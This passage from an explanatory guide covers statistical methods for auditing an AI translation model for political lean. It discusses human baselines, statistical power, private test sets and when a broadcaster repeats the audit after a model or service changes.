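C(40, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* changes out of 40. A result of 1.7 per cent is fairly strong evidence of a lean if the changes are independent. If ten of the 28 come from one speech in which the model kept using the same mild word, those ten should count as one.

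The calculation also takes for granted that chance alone would split the changes evenly, which is true only if the texts are matched.

The human translations provide a baseline for the model's result. If 40 changes by human translators split 24 to 16 in the government's favour, compared with 28 to 12 for the model, the difference could easily be due to chance. The broadcaster would have evidence that the model's translations favour the government, but hardly any evidence that they do so more than human translations.

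Forty changes are enough to detect a strong lean but not a weak one. If 70 per cent of a system's changes really favour the government, a test at the usual 5 per cent threshold will detect this about seven times in ten. If the true figure is 60 per cent, the test will detect it only about one time in five. A finding of "no significant lean" may therefore just mean that the audit was too small. A pilot helps the auditor choose the number of passages. If 8 per cent of passages in the pilot show a political change, the auditor needs about 500 passages to collect 40 changes.

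The auditor should also name one main comparison in advance, because separate tests for every topic, language and kind of change would probably produce at least one false finding of slant.

### When to repeat the audit

An audit applies only to the version it tested. After He and colleagues published the errors from their 2019 test of Google Translate and Bing, they noticed that some of the errors had disappeared. The companies may have improved their systems generally or fixed only those sentences, and retesting the same sentences can't show which. An auditor should therefore keep part of the test set private and add new passages for each audit.

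The broadcaster should repeat the full audit when it changes the model, even to a newer version from the same developer, because new training can alter refusals and tone without lowering the quality scores. It should also repeat the audit when it adopts a new standing instruction, word list, safety filter or language pair, or when the dispute itself changes. A new war, for example, brings new names that aren't on the old list of contested terms.

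Online services can change without an announcement, so the broadcaster can send the same 50 passages every month and compare the new translations with the stored ones. The repeated translations from the original audit show how much variation is normal. If the new translations differ from the old ones more than the old ones differed from each other, the service has probably changed. Annotators should then review the passages whose translations differ before anyone relies on the system for another quotation.
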